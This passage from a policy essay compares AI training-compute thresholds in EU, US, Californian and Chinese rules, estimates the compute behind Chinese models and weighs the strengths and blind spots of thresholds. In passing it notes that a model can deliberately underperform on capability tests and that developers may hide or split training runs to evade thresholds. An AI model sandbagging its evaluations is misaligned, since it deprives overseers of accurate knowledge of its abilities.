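These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

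The rules also apply to companies outside the EU that make a model available there, including by download. Moonshot AI could therefore have to run adversarial tests under EU rules because of the compute it used for Kimi K3, while most of its duties in China depend on whether its chatbot can influence public opinion.

### The American threshold at 10^26

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered companies hosting computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

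California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same 10^26 figure. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. *Beyond FLOPs* (Finn 2026) places the American states between the Trump administration's removal of barriers and the EU's comprehensive regulation.

The figure is the same in the American rule and China's export draft, but it serves very different purposes. In California, a developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish information about the model's safety. In China's export draft, the threshold matters only when the technology leaves the country.

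### Where Chinese models fall

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated training compute for models whose developers published little about it. By about mid-2025 it had found 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, four of them Chinese. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with estimates calculated from the formula where developers have published its inputs.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Source of the estimate | EU threshold of 10^25 |
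|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 2.5 × 10^24 | Formula | Below |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 | Formula | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula | Below |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | Formula, main run only | Just below, perhaps above in total |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Above |
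| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 1.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Above |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Above |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from test scores | Probably above |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Unknown | Number of training tokens not found | Above if it had more than 16 trillion tokens |

All the estimates fall between 10^23 and 10^26. Those based on test scores are the least reliable, since they differ from the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tried this method on Qwen2.5-72B, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

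DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the hardest case because its main run stopped about 3 per cent short of the threshold. After that run, DeepSeek trained specialist models in separate fields and used their outputs to train a single final model. The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the finished model's parameters. An online comparison of DeepSeek's models, *DeepSeek V4*, puts the compute for the previous version's later training at more than 10 per cent of that for its main run. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25. The model's legal position in Europe could depend on whether the specialists' training counts.

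Kimi K3 would have to have been trained on about 16 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained its earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same number would put K3 just below the threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would put it at 2.1 × 10^25. The larger token count is more plausible for a 2026 flagship. To reach 10^26 FLOP, K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro.

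Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Its size alone is not enough to work out its compute either.

The compute figure in the export draft would therefore cover few Chinese models, if any. K3 and V4-Pro fall into the draft's restricted tier under its other criteria, size and world ranking. A model with more total parameters can also take less compute to train than a smaller one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has about a quarter as many parameters as V4-Pro, but it uses all of them for every token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about four times as many as V4-Pro's main run.

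### Why the safety texts have no figure

Ordinary drafting practice may be enough to explain why Article 50 sets no compute threshold. Chinese statutes often set a criterion and leave the numbers to lower-level rules. The Data Security Law sets no figure for how many people's records make a dataset important, and the aviation regulator later supplied one. Zhang's group may have expected regulators to do the same for compute. This doesn't explain why the Framework and the generative AI measures lack a threshold, because such numbers usually appear in guidance and departmental rules.

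A second possible reason is economic. Officials may have avoided a compute threshold because it would make training a larger model legally riskier. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese leaders loosened controls after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that their companies had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, and new American controls on chip exports seemed to threaten the whole industry. Regulators softened the generative AI measures after scholars and companies objected to the first draft. This evidence concerns AI policy in general, so its application to compute thresholds is an inference.

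The export draft gives this explanation some support, because the ministries published a compute figure in a rule that does not apply to domestic training. But a threshold need not slow the industry much. If a duty to notify the regulator and test the model started at 10^25 operations, it would affect only a few large developers, and they could easily afford the paperwork.

Chip shortages may have made compute a less useful measure in China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less compute have to use it more efficiently. In Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Moonshot attributes part of its K3 model's strength to efficiency gains despite limited hardware. In July 2026, K3 ranked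 third in the world on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis.

If China adopted the EU's compute threshold, GLM-4, an outdated model, would be above it, while V4-Pro, one of the country's best, might be below it. That is a good reason to distrust the number, and Chinese developers' shortage of chips is well documented, but evidence that any regulator reasoned this way is missing. The argument would also weaken if Chinese companies had more computing power, and on paper Chinese chips are closing the gap, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

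The preference for adjustable criteria has the most direct support in the texts, including Article 61 of the Zhang draft and the official list for ethics review. Europe's experience shows why this flexibility is attractive. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated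 regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Rules can contain numbers and still be adjustable. The companion rules have a threshold of 1 million registered users, which the CAC could change by amending a departmental rule. A compute figure in a TC260 standard would be even easier to revise.

The simplest explanation may be that Chinese regulators have not needed a compute threshold. In the binding rules, they are mainly concerned with a service's influence on public opinion, and the compute behind a chatbot is a poor guide to how many people will believe it. A small model in a popular news app can matter more to the CAC than a huge one in a laboratory. This is also an inference, but it explains why the ministries chose a compute figure in the export draft, where they wanted to control the technology itself.

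### What compute fails to measure

Efficiency gains are the most visible problem for a fixed threshold. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new model's base version performs as well as V4-Pro's, although it activates only 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained it on the same 33 trillion tokens as V4-Pro, the 16 billion figure would give about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of V4-Pro's total. The two reports appeared within months of each other. Any threshold between the two totals would cover the older model but not its equally capable successor.

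Moonshot reports a similar trend. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the company's paper, says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. A compute threshold that was right for K2's generation would need to fall by more than half to cover equally capable models in K3's.

Training-compute thresholds also miss the ability a model gains from reasoning at run time. Users of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can choose between a quick answer, a slower mode with logical analysis and a maximum mode for the hardest problems. The training compute is the same in all three, but the model can do more when it has longer to think. An attacker with money could buy extra ability after release without changing the figure that the regulator has on file. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU AI Act nor the revoked US order attaches any duty to compute spent at run time.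 *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes larger initial training runs are the main source of new ability, and that recent events have undermined this assumption.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^26 operations to train a teacher model, and another company uses 10^24 to train a student on the teacher's answers. The student may have much of the teacher's skill, but its own training compute is well below the EU threshold. Regulators could add the teacher's compute to the student's, though a company that bought the answers through an API may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

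Observers disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. After K3's release, Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that the model challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Efficiency and distillation both lead a compute threshold to underrate a model, but if Angelopoulos is right, K3 is stronger evidence for the efficiency problem than for the distillation problem.

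There is also little to stop a developer from reporting a false number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute, or to detect training runs that a developer has hidden or split up to stay under a threshold.

### Why regulators might use it anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between initial training compute and ability has weakened, and that run-time reasoning and synthetic data have complicated it further. They still consider compute the best available proxy before deployment because the alternatives meet regulators' needs less well.

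The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before training whether its model will cross it. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so it can calculate the compute from the plan. Capability tests, by contrast, can start only once there is a model to test. If Moonshot had planned K3 with 104 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it would have known before training began that the model would pass 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main training run.

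A model also cannot change the number of operations that went into its training, whereas it can deliberately do badly in a test. The developer can lie about this number, but chip suppliers and cloud companies have records that might expose the lie without revealing the model's design.

Another argument for compute thresholds is that compute is expensive, so a high threshold concentrates the duties on companies that can afford to meet them and exempts most start-ups and university groups. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that thresholds are objective and allow early intervention, and recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise them.

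Erben and colleagues want regulators to use a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time for closer scrutiny, rather than treat it as a fixed level of danger. China's export draft uses a top-ten ranking for a similar purpose, but a ranking requires finished models and agreed tests, whereas a developer can check a compute figure independently.

Compute thresholds are therefore easiest to defend as a trigger for testing, with the results deciding what safeguards a model needs. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer runs some unnecessary tests, which is tolerable. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and efficiency gains make this more common each year. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly remedies the problem, but the Commission first has to learn that such a model exists.

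A Chinese safety rule that used the export draft's threshold of 10^26 would cover none of the Chinese models in the table that have a known estimate. A threshold of 10^25 would cover several, but whether it covered V4-Pro would depend on which stages of training the rule counted. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover V4-Pro either way, but would still exclude DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It might also exclude V4.1-Flash, despite that model's ability.
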